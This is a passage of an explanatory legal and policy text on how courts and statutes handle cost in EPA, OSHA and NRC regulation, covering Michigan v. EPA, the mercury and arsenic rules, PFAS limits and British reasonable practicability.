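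In *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014), the Court allowed EPA to use cost for a different purpose, dividing a cleanup among states. The Clean Air Act forbids polluters in one state from emitting "in amounts which will . . . contribute significantly" to another state's failure to meet an air standard. Often several states pollute the same city, and EPA has to decide how much each must cut.

Suppose two states each send 20 tons of a pollutant to a city, and the total must fall by 20 tons. State X has already installed good equipment, so cutting each further ton would cost it $3,000. State Y has done little and can cut pollution for $300 a ton. If each state cuts 10 tons, the total cost is $33,000. If Y makes the whole cut, the total is $6,000. EPA's method was close to having Y make the whole cut. It set a price per ton and required states to remove whatever pollution their plants could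 remove at that price.

Scalia objected that the statute refers to amounts of pollution, and that how cheaply a state can reduce its share is unrelated to how much it contributes. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for six justices, replied that Congress had not explained how to divide responsibility among multiple contributing states. She called EPA's solution "permissible, workable, and equitable" (quoted in EPA's *Environmental Protection Agency et al. v. EME Homer City Generation, L. P.*), partly because it demanded more of states that had previously done less. In *Unpacking EME Homer*, Farber reads the decision as giving EPA broad discretion.

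Ginsburg's opinion let EPA consider cost when deciding who had to clean the air. It did not weaken *American Trucking*, which barred EPA from considering cost when setting air quality standards.

### Power plants: cost required

Mercury from coal-fired power plants settles in water and builds up in fish. Children whose mothers were exposed to high doses during pregnancy have been late to walk and talk, and some have had cerebral palsy. Since 1990 Congress has required EPA to regulate any industrial source that emits more than 10 tons a year of one hazardous air pollutant, or 25 tons of several. Congress treated power plants differently because a new program against acid rain might reduce their emissions anyway. EPA had to study the danger that would remain and regulate the plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary".

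EPA found in 2000 that regulating mercury from power plants was appropriate and necessary. It reversed itself in 2005, lost in court in 2008, and in 2012 reaffirmed the finding and issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards. It called regulation appropriate because the pollution was dangerous and controls existed, and necessary because other rules had not removed the danger. EPA said cost was irrelevant to the finding.

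The president's order still required EPA to prepare a cost-benefit analysis. EPA estimated that the standards would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year, while the direct benefits of cutting mercury and other hazardous pollutants would be only $4–6 million. This estimate was low partly because EPA could put a dollar value on only one effect, the IQ loss in children whose families eat freshwater fish they have caught. But the equipment that removes hazardous pollutants also reduces sulfur dioxide and fine particles. Including these indirect benefits, such as up to 11,000 fewer early deaths a year, raised the total to $37–90 billion.

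Michigan, 22 other states and industry groups sued. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that EPA had been wrong to ignore cost.

Scalia began with the word "appropriate", which he thought naturally covers every relevant factor. Agencies had long treated cost as central to deciding whether to regulate, and he thought it irrational to spend billions of dollars for a few dollars in health benefits. He also counted harm to health as a cost. The government's lawyer had conceded that, on EPA's reading, regulation would be "appropriate" even if the control equipment damaged people's health more than the pollution did.

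He also found evidence in the surrounding text, where Congress had ordered a separate study of mercury covering health, the environment and the cost of controls. EPA had cited that study as proof that Congress cared about environmental effects, but disregarded the same evidence that Congress cared about cost. *American Trucking* did not help the agency, because "requisite to protect the public health" refers to a single consideration, while "appropriate" includes many.

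EPA's last defense was that it could consider cost later, when it decided how strict the limits should be. Scalia compared this to deciding to buy a Ferrari without thinking about cost because one plans to think about it when choosing the sound system. Once EPA made its finding, it had to impose minimum limits based on the cleanest 12 percent of similar plants, regardless of cost. It could weigh cost only when deciding whether to set stricter limits.

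Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that unless Congress indicates otherwise, an agency must take cost into account "in some manner" before it imposes significant burdens. All nine justices therefore accepted a default rule in favor of considering cost, and they disagreed only about when EPA had to do so.

Kagan saw the finding as the start of a long process in which EPA would consider cost repeatedly. The minimum limits were based on the cleanest plants, which were businesses and must have considered cost when they chose their controls. EPA could group plants with similar technical problems, so that none had to match a plant with a much easier task. It set a limit stricter than the minimum only once. It could not have estimated the cost accurately in 2000, because it had not yet decided what to require. Kagan thought the finding was more like deciding to replace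 worn-out brake pads before comparing prices than like buying a Ferrari.

The majority was right that EPA's finding committed the industry to most of the expense. The cleanest plants might also have been clean because another law required it, in which case their emissions would be weak evidence of what was worth paying for. Kagan's point about the difficulty of estimating cost applies to 2000 but not to 2012, when EPA had an estimate.

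The Court would probably have upheld the rule if EPA had relied on that estimate, since even the low end of the benefits was almost four times the cost. But a court may uphold a decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it, and EPA had insisted that its analysis "played no role". The Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis and left EPA to decide how to account for cost.

### The mercury rule since 2015

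The standards stayed in force while EPA reconsidered its finding, and they remain in force. In April 2016 EPA found that the cost was justified. Under its preferred method, EPA compared the $9.6 billion cost with the industry's revenue, found that it was about 3 percent, and considered whether companies could bear it while still supplying reliable electricity. This was closer to a feasibility test than to a comparison of costs with benefits, although EPA also offered its cost-benefit analysis as an independent reason. Opponents sued, but the D.C. Circuit suspended the case in 2017 and never ruled on EPA's method.

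By 2018, according to Harvard EELP, utility trade groups were asking EPA to keep the rule. Their members had already installed the equipment and worried that repeal would make it harder to recover the cost. EPA withdrew its finding anyway in May 2020 but left the limits in place. It compared the full cost with the tiny direct benefits and gave little weight to the indirect ones. In 2023, under another administration, EPA restored the finding, and nobody challenged that decision in court. By then EPA had concluded that its 2012 forecast overstated the cost, probably by billions of dollars a year.

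The dispute then moved to how strict the limits should be. Congress requires EPA to do two reviews within eight years of setting limits on hazardous pollutants. EPA must check whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it must separately revise the limits "as necessary", taking new technology into account. In 2024 EPA found the remaining risk acceptable but tightened the limits because the technology had improved. It cut the limit on particles that carry toxic metals by two-thirds and the mercury limit for plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, by 70 percent. It also required continuous monitoring. President Trump exempted 68 generating units from the new requirements in April 2025, and EPA repealed them in February 2026, so the 2012 limits apply again.

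EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) relies on *Michigan*, the case the agency had lost. EPA reasons that if "appropriate and necessary" includes cost, then "necessary" does too. It adds that when the remaining cancer risk is below one in a million, new controls must be relatively cheap to count as necessary. For the toxic metals concerned, the highest risk from any coal plant was 0.3 in a million.

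The argument about cost has a fair chance in court, since EPA has long considered cost in these reviews. The argument about risk is weaker. Congress created separate reviews of risk and technology, and if a low risk makes better technology unnecessary, the technology review adds little. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, reports that critics made this objection and pointed out that 93 percent of the industry already met the stricter particle limit. EPA answered that this high compliance rate did not make the cost reasonable when so little risk remained.

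Environmental groups and Democratic-led states challenged the repeal in March 2026. The groups also asked EPA to reconsider it, and in May they asked the D.C. Circuit to pause their suit for six months while the agency decided. EPA opposed the pause.

### Whether indirect benefits should count

Hart-Curran compares EPA's analysis of the 2024 limits with its analysis of their repeal. Both analyses cover 2028 to 2037, but they use dollars from slightly different years.

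| Effect | 2024 limits | 2026 repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | $790 million in costs | $670 million in savings |
| Fine particles and ozone | $260 million in health benefits | No estimate |
| Carbon dioxide | $130 million in climate benefits | No estimate |
| Mercury and other toxic metals | Benefits with no dollar value | Harms with no dollar value |

EPA expects the repeal to raise power plants' mercury emissions by 1,422 pounds, or 23 percent, in 2030. It acknowledges that fine particles and ozone harm people, but it has not estimated how many people the extra pollution will harm or the dollar value of that harm. It cites uncertainty, the same reason it gave in January 2026 when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing these two pollutants.

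Leaving out the indirect benefits did not reverse the result for the 2024 limits, which had $390 million in quantified benefits, less than half their cost. The limits passed a cost-benefit test only if the cuts in mercury and other metals, which EPA did not value in dollars, were worth at least another $400 million. For the original 2012 rule, the indirect benefits decided the result, because they made up more than 99.9 percent of the benefits EPA could quantify.

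In *Michigan*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether EPA could have counted indirect benefits. The best legal argument against counting them is that fine particles have their own program, with its own procedures. At oral argument, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that EPA was using a mercury rule to get around the limits Congress had placed on that program. EPA should not be able to regulate particles under whatever statute it likes, but here the mercury in the air gave it a reason to act. The remaining question was whether acting would do more good than harm, and a correct answer has to include the 11,000 deaths a year that the rule would prevent by reducing particles.

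Scalia's own reasoning also supports counting indirect benefits. He insisted that an agency consider harm its rule might do to health, such as pollution from the control equipment. It would be odd to require an agency to count these indirect harms but forbid it to count indirect benefits. The agency does have to avoid counting the same lives twice. If another rule would have removed the particles anyway, their removal is not a benefit of the mercury rule.

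### Sunstein's default principles

Cass Sunstein had proposed a general answer before three of the four rulings. In *Cost-Benefit Default Principles* (2001), he observed that federal courts had been reading unclear statutes to let agencies ignore trivial risks, consider new dangers that a rule might create, ask whether compliance was feasible, take cost into account and weigh costs against benefits. He approved, and argued that courts should usually require agencies to do these things unless Congress had indicated otherwise. Legislators who write a law about one danger seldom foresee everything it will affect. Sunstein thought courts should not assume that they wanted rules that do more harm than good, and that Congress could correct a court that misjudged its intent.

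One objection is that Congress asks for a cost comparison explicitly when it wants one. The Court made this point in the cotton dust case and used the same reasoning in *American Trucking*. If courts read cost into every provision that omits it, they erase a distinction that legislators may have fought over.

Congress is also less likely to correct mistakes than Sunstein suggests. It wrote most of these statutes in the 1970s, before anyone had announced a default in favor of considering cost, and passing an amendment is hard. It has never reversed the Benzene ruling. But mistakes made under a default against considering cost would be just as hard to correct, so this is mainly a reason for courts to be careful about either default.

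Another objection is that a duty to weigh costs against benefits favors whichever side has better numbers, and companies usually know their costs better than anyone knows the harm they cause. The estimate of $4–6 million in benefits from cutting mercury is an extreme example. Technology-based standards avoid this problem because a regulator can require what the cleanest plants already do without first putting a dollar value on the harm. Dorf (2009), in *Why the Supreme Court Decision Upholding Cost-Benefit Analysis*, warned against using the *Entergy* ruling to discredit such standards.

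These objections are much stronger against a duty to show that benefits exceed costs than against the duty in *Michigan* to give cost some consideration. An agency that has considered cost can still conclude that protecting children from mercury is worth the cost, even if it can put a value on only part of the harm. Courts can reasonably presume that Congress wanted agencies to consider cost, but they have less reason to presume that it wanted a full cost-benefit test, which it has rarely written into law.

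### After Loper Bright

*Entergy* and *EME Homer City* both depended on deference to EPA. The Court asked whether the agency's reading of the statute was reasonable, so EPA could have considered cost under one administration and stopped under the next. *Loper Bright* ended that deference in 2024.

Under *Loper Bright*, an agency has a choice about cost only if the best reading of the statute is that Congress gave it one. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion cited the mercury provision as an example of a statute that leaves an agency some discretion. The holding in *Michigan*, that EPA may decide how to account for cost but may not ignore it, is therefore consistent with *Loper Bright*.

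Roberts also wrote that the Court was not reopening its earlier decisions, so EPA can still consider cost when regulating cooling-water intakes and cross-state pollution. The change matters for provisions the Court has not yet interpreted, including the instruction to revise limits on hazardous pollutants "as necessary". EPA can point out that "necessary" is a flexible word, but judges will decide for themselves whether it lets the agency excuse an industry from better technology because the remaining risk is low. Critics of the repeal have already argued that this is not the best reading.

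Agencies will find it harder to reverse themselves by reinterpreting a statute. A ruling that EPA's current view of cost is the best reading of the statute would bind a later administration that wanted stricter rules, while a ruling against that view would bind the current one.

### The memorandum on unlawful regulations

In an April 9, 2025 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump ordered agencies to find and repeal existing rules that conflict with any of ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Michigan*. He told them to skip public comment where the law's good-cause exception allows it. In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House treated *Michigan* as a reason to repeal any regulation whose public benefits do not justify its costs, or for which the agency never compared the two.

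In *Michigan*, the Court interpreted only the phrase "appropriate and necessary" in one provision. It declined to require a formal cost-benefit analysis and explained why EPA still may not consider cost when it sets air quality standards. The decision also does not turn OSHA's feasibility mandate into a cost-benefit mandate. A president can still ask agencies to reconsider expensive rules where their statutes leave room, but the agency has to defend doing so as a policy choice.

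Skipping public comment is risky too. Agencies may do so only when comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and people are likely to have evidence on whether an old rule's costs are justified. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes the D.C. Circuit's 2026 ruling on fine particles as a refusal to let the government change a rule without a valid procedure, though the ruling was not about this exception. With mercury, EPA took the slower route of proposing the repeal and accepting comments, so its opponents have to attack its reasons rather than a lack of public comment.

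### How to write each result into a statute

A legislature can avoid most of this litigation by stating what it wants.

| What the agency should do | Wording that should achieve it |
|---|---|
| Ignore cost | Set the level that protects health, "without consideration of costs" |
| Decide for itself whether cost matters | The agency "may consider costs and shall determine what weight, if any, to give them" |
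| Consider cost, by any reasonable method | Regulate where "appropriate and necessary, after considering costs" |
| Consider only what the industry can afford | Protect health "to the extent feasible" |
| Regulate only if a rule is worth its cost | Regulate only if "the benefits of the rule justify its costs" |

A drafter can exclude cost without mentioning it if the statute names health as the only criterion, as with the air standards. Expressly excluding cost, as Congress did for chemicals in 2016, is still safer. Express permission to consider cost has become more important since *Loper Bright*, because an agency can no longer count on judges to accept its interpretation of a statute that does not mention cost.

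The drafter also has to specify which decision the words apply to. An agency decides whether to regulate, how strict to be and how soon companies must comply, and it can consider cost in some of these decisions and not others. *Michigan* reached the Supreme Court because Congress had mentioned cost for one decision and left it unclear whether cost mattered for another.

If a statute requires the agency to compare benefits with costs, it should state whether indirect benefits and indirect costs count, and whether the agency may act when it cannot quantify an important benefit. For power-plant mercury, counting indirect benefits raised the estimate from $6 million a year to as much as $90 billion.

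## Arsenic in drinking water and other statutes that combine tests

A legislature can write a combined mandate, which applies two or more tests in sequence, so that the agency ignores cost at one step and considers it at another. The Safe Drinking Water Act uses a health test, a feasibility test and a cost-benefit test to set a single limit. American nuclear law and British workplace law combine their tests differently, and each has its own rule for when cost starts to count.

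### Three tests for tap water

The act (*National drinking water regulations*, U.S. Code) requires EPA to start by setting a goal for a contaminant at the level where no known or anticipated harm to health occurs, with an adequate margin of safety. EPA does not consider cost when setting the goal, and water suppliers do not have to meet it. For a carcinogen with no known safe level, the goal is normally zero.

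EPA then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as "feasible", meaning achievable with the best available technology that works in the field, "taking cost into consideration". EPA judges cost by what large water systems can afford, whereas OSHA asks whether an industry would survive the cost.

Congress added the last test in 1996. EPA must now publish an analysis of costs and benefits with each proposed limit and state whether the benefits justify the costs. If they don't, EPA may adopt a weaker limit that "maximizes health risk reduction benefits at a cost that is justified by the benefits". Because the statute says "may", EPA can also keep the feasible limit despite that finding.

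The 1996 amendments also resolve several questions that caused trouble under other statutes. EPA must count the benefit of removing other contaminants along with the regulated one, but not if a different rule would remove them anyway. It may depart from the feasible limit if the treatment would make the water more dangerous in some other way. A court can overturn EPA's judgment about costs and benefits only if it is arbitrary and capricious. That test is easier for EPA to meet than the substantial-evidence test, which a court used to overturn its asbestos ban. When EPA revises a limit, the new one must protect health at least as well as the old one.

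### The 2001 limit on arsenic

Arsenic gets into drinking water mainly from natural rock, and at high concentrations it causes cancer of the bladder, lungs and skin. The old limit was 50 micrograms per liter. EPA was working on a stricter one but delayed it in 1995 to study the health effects and look for cheaper treatment for small water systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*. A year later, Congress ordered EPA to finish the rule by January 2001.

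EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance* (2001) set the goal for arsenic in drinking water at zero and found that 3 micrograms per liter was feasible. The agency had little direct evidence of the health effects of such small amounts. It relied mainly on cancer rates in rural Taiwan, where people drank far more arsenic, and assumed that risk falls in proportion to the dose. It adjusted for the arsenic that people there got from food and cooking water, then published a range of risks without choosing a best estimate.

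These are its yearly figures in millions of 1999 dollars, with costs at a 3 percent discount rate. The last two columns compare each limit with the next weaker one.

| Limit (micrograms per liter) | Cost | Benefits | Further cost | Further benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 66–75 | 67 | 66–75 |
| 10 (adopted) | 180 | 140–198 | 114 | 73–122 |
| 5 | 415 | 191–356 | 234 | 52–158 |
| 3 (feasible) | 698 | 214–491 | 283 | 23–135 |

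EPA concluded that the benefits of the feasible limit did not justify its cost. It therefore used its power to relax a limit, which it had done only once before, for uranium the previous month. It also dropped the limit of 5 it had proposed in June 2000, which would have cost more than twice as much as a limit of 10.

The estimated benefits of a limit of 10 parts per billion exceeded its costs only toward the top of their range. At a 7 percent discount rate, which raised the cost to $206 million, the benefits did not exceed the costs anywhere in the range. EPA answered that the act does not require monetized benefits to equal or exceed costs, and pointed to benefits it had not quantified, such as preventing other cancers and heart disease.

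This was a better use of unquantified benefits than in the asbestos case. At the low end of the range, the limit's quantified benefits fell $41 million short of its costs. EPA valued each death avoided at $6.1 million, so the unquantified benefits had to be worth about seven avoided deaths a year to make up the difference. EPA had already counted at least 21 from bladder and lung cancer. It seems fairly plausible that all the other diseases together would add a third as much.

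The choice between 10 and 20 depended more on the wording of the act. An agency required to maximize net benefit would have had no clear answer, because 10 has the larger net benefit at the top of the range and 20 has the larger at the bottom. EPA rejected 20 because the act required it to maximize the reduction in health risk, as long as the benefits justified the cost. When the estimates don't show which of two limits has the larger net benefit, that requirement favors the stricter one.

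### The fight over the benefits

Jason Burnett and the economist Robert Hahn criticized the rule in "Costly Benefit" (2001), an article in the magazine *Regulation*. They started with EPA's figure of 28 lives saved a year, doubled it to allow for other cancers, and divided it by five because the body can process most of a small dose of arsenic, which left 11 lives. They also assumed that the cancers would appear 20 years after exposure and applied a 7 percent discount rate, which cut the value of each death avoided from $6.1 million to $1.8 million. Their estimate of the benefits came to $20 million a year, against costs of $210 million.

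Burnett and Hahn admitted that they had no strong basis for several of these numbers and said the scientists they approached were reluctant to supply better ones. Dividing by five is the weakest step, because nobody knew how much safer processed arsenic is. Burnett and Hahn also reported that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits even on their highest estimate, 110 lives a year. But that result depends on the discount rate. At 3 percent, 110 lives would be worth more than $400 million, about twice the cost of the rule.

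In *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, Sunstein (2002) found that, under reasonable assumptions, estimates could range from 0 to 112 lives saved a year and from $0 to $560 million in benefits. He concluded that no decision was obviously right, that almost any decision would be easy to attack in court, and that judges should therefore defer to the agency. He wanted agencies to have the power to issue more targeted rules. Burnett and Hahn also considered treating only some water systems.

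*The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Coplan 2018) makes the opposite objection, that EPA accepted some cancer deaths to spare water suppliers an excessive cost, and that nobody compensates the people who die. On EPA's figures, lowering the limit from 10 micrograms per liter to the feasible level of 3 would have prevented another 11 to 44 fatal cancers each year and cost another $517 million, or about $12–46 million for each death prevented. Coplan is right that a few people bear the harm, but the people at risk from drinking water are largely those who would pay for treatment through their bills. This makes it fairer to weigh costs against deaths here than when a factory would pay and its neighbors are at risk.

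EPA published the arsenic rule two days after George W. Bush became president. Western states, water utilities and mining companies opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Even Minute Levels of Arsenic Could Cause Cancer, Study Says*. The new administration postponed it and asked for another scientific review. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001), agreed with the council's earlier findings of a high cancer risk. On October 31, 2001, EPA said it would not delay the rule further, and water suppliers had to comply from January 2006.

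### The 2024 limits on PFAS

In April 2024 EPA used the same sequence for PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in firefighting foam and nonstick coatings. For two of them, PFOA and PFOS, it set a goal of zero and a limit of 4 parts per trillion, about the lowest concentration that laboratories could reliably measure. For three others it set both the goal and the limit at 10 parts per trillion, because it had identified a safe level and suppliers could reach it. It also limited certain mixtures. EPA estimated the yearly costs and the quantified yearly benefits at about $1.5 billion each, judged that the benefits justified the costs, and did not relax any of the limits.

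The limits are still in force, but on May 18, 2026, EPA proposed to repeal the three limits of 10 parts per trillion and the limit on mixtures. It also proposed to let suppliers apply for a two-year extension, until April 2031, to meet the limits on PFOA and PFOS. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither proposal was final as of November 21. It also reports that of 10,129 water systems with complete test results, 1,147 had at least one average above 4 parts per trillion for PFOA or PFOS. Those systems serve about 54.7 million people.

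EPA's reason for the repeal is procedural. The act requires EPA to take comments on a preliminary decision to regulate a contaminant, and allows it to propose a limit "concurrent with the determination to regulate". In 2023 EPA published its preliminary decision and its proposed limits together. It now argues that it should have made the decision final before proposing the limits.

An argument based on cost would have conflicted with the rule that a revised limit must protect health at least as well as the old one. EPA also cannot withdraw a decision to regulate, as the D.C. Circuit held in 2023 in a case about perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel. The procedural argument avoids both obstacles by treating the original decision as invalid. In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to strike down the limits on that ground without full argument, and in March it refused to put that part of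 the case on hold. It heard the case on September 18, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

### Adequate protection at nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure that nuclear power plants provide "adequate protection" to the public. Another section lets the Commission go further to minimize danger to life and property.

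The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1985 rule on when it would order changes at existing plants seemed to let it consider cost in every case. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The court held that the Commission must secure adequate protection whatever it costs, and may weigh costs only when it demands more than that. Adequate protection does not mean zero risk. The Commission rewrote the rule in 1988. It can now order whatever adequate protection requires without considering cost, but any further improvement must substantially increase safety and be worth its cost.

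Which test applies therefore depends on where adequate protection ends, and the Commission decides that. The same scientists' group objected that the new rule did not define the term, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1989 that the Commission could define it case by case. The Commission has published numerical safety goals. One is that people living near a reactor should face a risk of sudden death from a reactor accident below 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. The Commission treats these goals as aims and does not use them to define adequate protection.

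The classification affected how the Commission responded to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. In 2012 it ordered American plants to prepare backup equipment that could cool their reactors in a long power failure. It called the equipment necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost. Its staff also recommended filters to trap radioactive material if operators had to vent a damaged reactor. They treated these as an extra improvement and found that the benefits they could quantify were smaller than the cost. The Commission declined to order the filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015.

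A commission barred from considering cost can still let cost influence which side of the line it places a measure on. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because the commission has never defined the line.

Federal policy has put more weight on building reactors since 2025. In January 2025, the Commission adopted a new mission statement about enabling the use of nuclear energy, as Congress had required in 2024. In May, President Trump ordered the Commission to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, and to reconsider both its assumption that any dose of radiation adds some cancer risk and its policy of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. He also ordered it to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. In June, he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

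Under the 1987 ruling, the Commission still may not use the value of nuclear power to justify less than adequate protection. But it can conclude that a weaker requirement is adequate. If it gives a reasoned explanation based on evidence about radiation, challengers would have difficulty overturning that conclusion.

### Reasonable practicability in Britain

British law has the employer apply the balancing test instead of the regulator. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road fell on him. The Coal Board had not supported that stretch, and argued that supporting every road in its mines would cost too much.

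The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board, which had shown nothing about the cost and risk on that particular road. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must compare the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The employer may skip the precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the employer must prove that it is.

This is a cost-benefit test weighted toward safety. Suppose a machine guard costs £50,000 and has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a death. If analysts value a death avoided at £2 million, the guard is worth £20,000 and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the employer must spend up to £60,000, which covers the guard. The courts have never fixed the multiple. In its guidance, the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator,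 cites factors of up to 3 for workers and between 2 and 10 for the public, with higher factors for greater risks.

On its own, this test would allow a very dangerous activity to continue if making it safer cost enough. The Executive therefore added an upper limit, first for nuclear plants in 1988 and then more generally in 2001. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever reducing it would cost. Below about 1 in a million, it does not usually press for further reductions. Employers have to apply the balancing test to risks between these levels. The British system therefore has a published figure for where cost starts to matter, although only as guidance, while American nuclear law has none.

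In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported that nuclear companies and their regulators were spending disproportionate sums to reduce small risks. It recommended clearer guidance on how much spending is enough.

### What a sequence gains and what it costs

The order of the tests determines what happens when analysts cannot measure a benefit. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA needed a favorable comparison of costs and benefits before it could regulate, so missing numbers made a rule harder to justify. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the feasible limit applies unless EPA chooses to relax it, so missing numbers can leave the stricter limit in place.

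A sequence of tests also makes compromises visible. Anyone can see that EPA's goal for arsenic is zero, that suppliers could feasibly reach 3 and that EPA set the limit at 10 because of the cost. The law doesn't let EPA be this open when it sets an air quality standard for a pollutant with no safe level.

Statutes that combine tests require more work and time from the agency. For arsenic, EPA had to defend a risk estimate, a feasible level and a comparison of four possible limits, and opponents could attack any of them. Even if EPA meets every deadline in the Safe Drinking Water Act, more than nine years can pass between its decision to regulate a contaminant and the day the last supplier has to comply. EPA often misses those deadlines. It decided to regulate perchlorate in 2011 and had still set no limit in 2020, when it tried to withdraw the decision.

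In 1990, Congress tried to speed up the regulation of hazardous air pollutants by requiring technology-based limits first and a review of the remaining health risk later. Rosenthal and colleagues note that Congress used a numerical level of cancer risk only to trigger that review.

This order puts the test that needs the least information first, so people get some protection while scientists study the harm. It postpones the hard question but doesn't make it easier, because, as Mank pointed out, the second step uses essentially the same vague health test that had failed before 1990.

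The drinking water act lets EPA issue an interim limit before analyzing the costs and benefits if it finds an urgent threat to public health. EPA must then finish the analysis within three years and reissue or revise the limit within five.

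## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the arsenic limit with the seven main cases before it. The last column gives the number of years from an agency's first proposal until it issued a rule that lasted. For car exhaust, the period runs from the 1970 act until the original limits took effect, and for mercury, from EPA's finding in 2000 until the 2012 standards.

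| Case | Key words in the statute | What the agency had to show | Role of cost | Effect of missing evidence | Result in court | Years to a lasting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline (*Ethyl*) | "will endanger" | A significant risk of harm | None in judging the danger | EPA could combine inconclusive studies | Upheld, 1976 | Almost 2 |
| Lead in air (*Lead Industries*) | "requisite to protect the public health" | A reasoned path from harm to limit | Forbidden | EPA could make the limit stricter, as a margin of safety | Upheld, 1980 | 1 |
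| Benzene | "reasonably necessary or appropriate"; "to the extent feasible" | A significant risk, then feasibility | Only what the industry could bear | The old, weaker limit stayed | Struck down, 1980 | 10 |
| Cotton dust | "to the extent feasible" | A significant risk, and controls that worked and were affordable | Only what the industry could bear | OSHA could use a rough cost estimate | Mostly upheld, 1981 | 1½ |
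| Car exhaust (*International Harvester*) | Cuts of about 90 percent by fixed dates | A reliable forecast that companies could comply | None in the limits, but a reason for delay | Companies got more time | Refusal of a delay sent back, 1973 | 10–24 |
| Asbestos (*Corrosion Proof*) | "unreasonable risk"; "least burdensome" | Benefits worth the cost, and no milder rule that would do | Central | Products stayed on the market | Mostly struck down, 1991 | 38 |
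| Power-plant mercury (*Michigan*) | "appropriate and necessary" | That it had considered cost | Required, by any reasonable method | EPA could still rely on benefits it could not price | Finding rejected in 2015, limits left in force | 12 |
| Arsenic | "feasible"; "justified by the benefits" | A feasible limit, and reasons for relaxing it | Could relax the limit | The feasible limit applied unless EPA relaxed it | Never overturned | Under 1 |

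The last column is a rough measure because it leaves out the study before a proposal and the time companies had to comply. But it shows how long a loss in court can delay a rule. OSHA took seven years to replace the benzene rule after the Supreme Court struck it down, and EPA took 33 years to replace the asbestos ban.

### Who loses when the facts are unknown

In all eight cases, the agency had to decide before it knew something important, such as how much lead from exhaust got into people's blood or how many drivers would crash with new brake linings. If an agency can act without that knowledge, companies may pay for unnecessary controls, but if it has to wait, people may fall ill from an exposure it could have stopped. The mandates differ most in how they deal with this uncertainty, even more than in how they treat cost.

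The cases differ in how much the agency had to show before it could regulate. In *Ethyl*, EPA could restrict lead in gasoline on evidence that would not have convinced most scientists, though the same discretion would have let it choose not to. In Benzene and *Corrosion Proof*, the agencies lost even though nobody seriously doubted that the substance caused cancer. OSHA lost in Benzene because it had not shown that the risk at 10 parts per million was significant, and EPA lost in *Corrosion Proof* largely because it had not estimated how many lives a milder measure would save.

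A feasibility mandate changes which facts the agency needs. Once OSHA had shown that cotton dust posed a significant risk, it had to learn about ventilation and profits rather than harm to workers' lungs. Those facts are usually easier to get, because an engineer can test a fan in weeks, while a cancer may take 20 years to appear. But companies hold much of the information about controls, and the cotton industry withheld some of it.

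Several cases don't fit this pattern neatly. Congress meant carmakers to bear the risk that the technology would not be ready, but in *International Harvester* the court moved much of that risk back to the public because it thought a shutdown would be worse than a year of dirtier air. The "ample margin of safety" for hazardous air pollutants should have made uncertainty count against polluters, but EPA avoided listing the pollutants, so placing the burden of proof on polluters did little for the public.

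Arsenic is an exception because regulation was the default, and the feasible limit applied unless EPA chose to relax it. A cost-benefit test therefore favors companies mainly when the default is no regulation.

### Whether statutory words change what agencies do

Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, tested whether EPA had behaved differently under different mandates. They collected EPA's own estimates of costs and cancers for 39 uses of asbestos, 245 uses of pesticides on food crops, and 40 sources of hazardous air pollutants. The chemical and pesticide statutes required EPA to weigh costs against benefits, while the section on hazardous air pollutants required it to protect health.

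For asbestos, they assumed that EPA gave a weight *a* to each cancer case a ban would avoid and a weight *b* to each million dollars it would cost. EPA would then ban a product if *a* × cases was greater than *b* × cost, so it would accept a cost of up to *a* ÷ *b* million dollars per case avoided. They estimated the weights from the products EPA had chosen to ban, which gave 4.85 ÷ 0.099, or about $49 million per case. They used similar models for the other decisions.

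| Decisions | Implied value of avoiding one cancer case (1989 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Asbestos | $49 million |
| Pesticides, for workers who apply them | $52 million |
| Hazardous air pollutants, before the 1987 *Vinyl Chloride* ruling | $15 million |
| The same, after the ruling, where the most exposed person's lifetime risk was below 1 in 10,000 | $15 million |
| The same, after the ruling, where that risk was higher | No clear sign that cost mattered |

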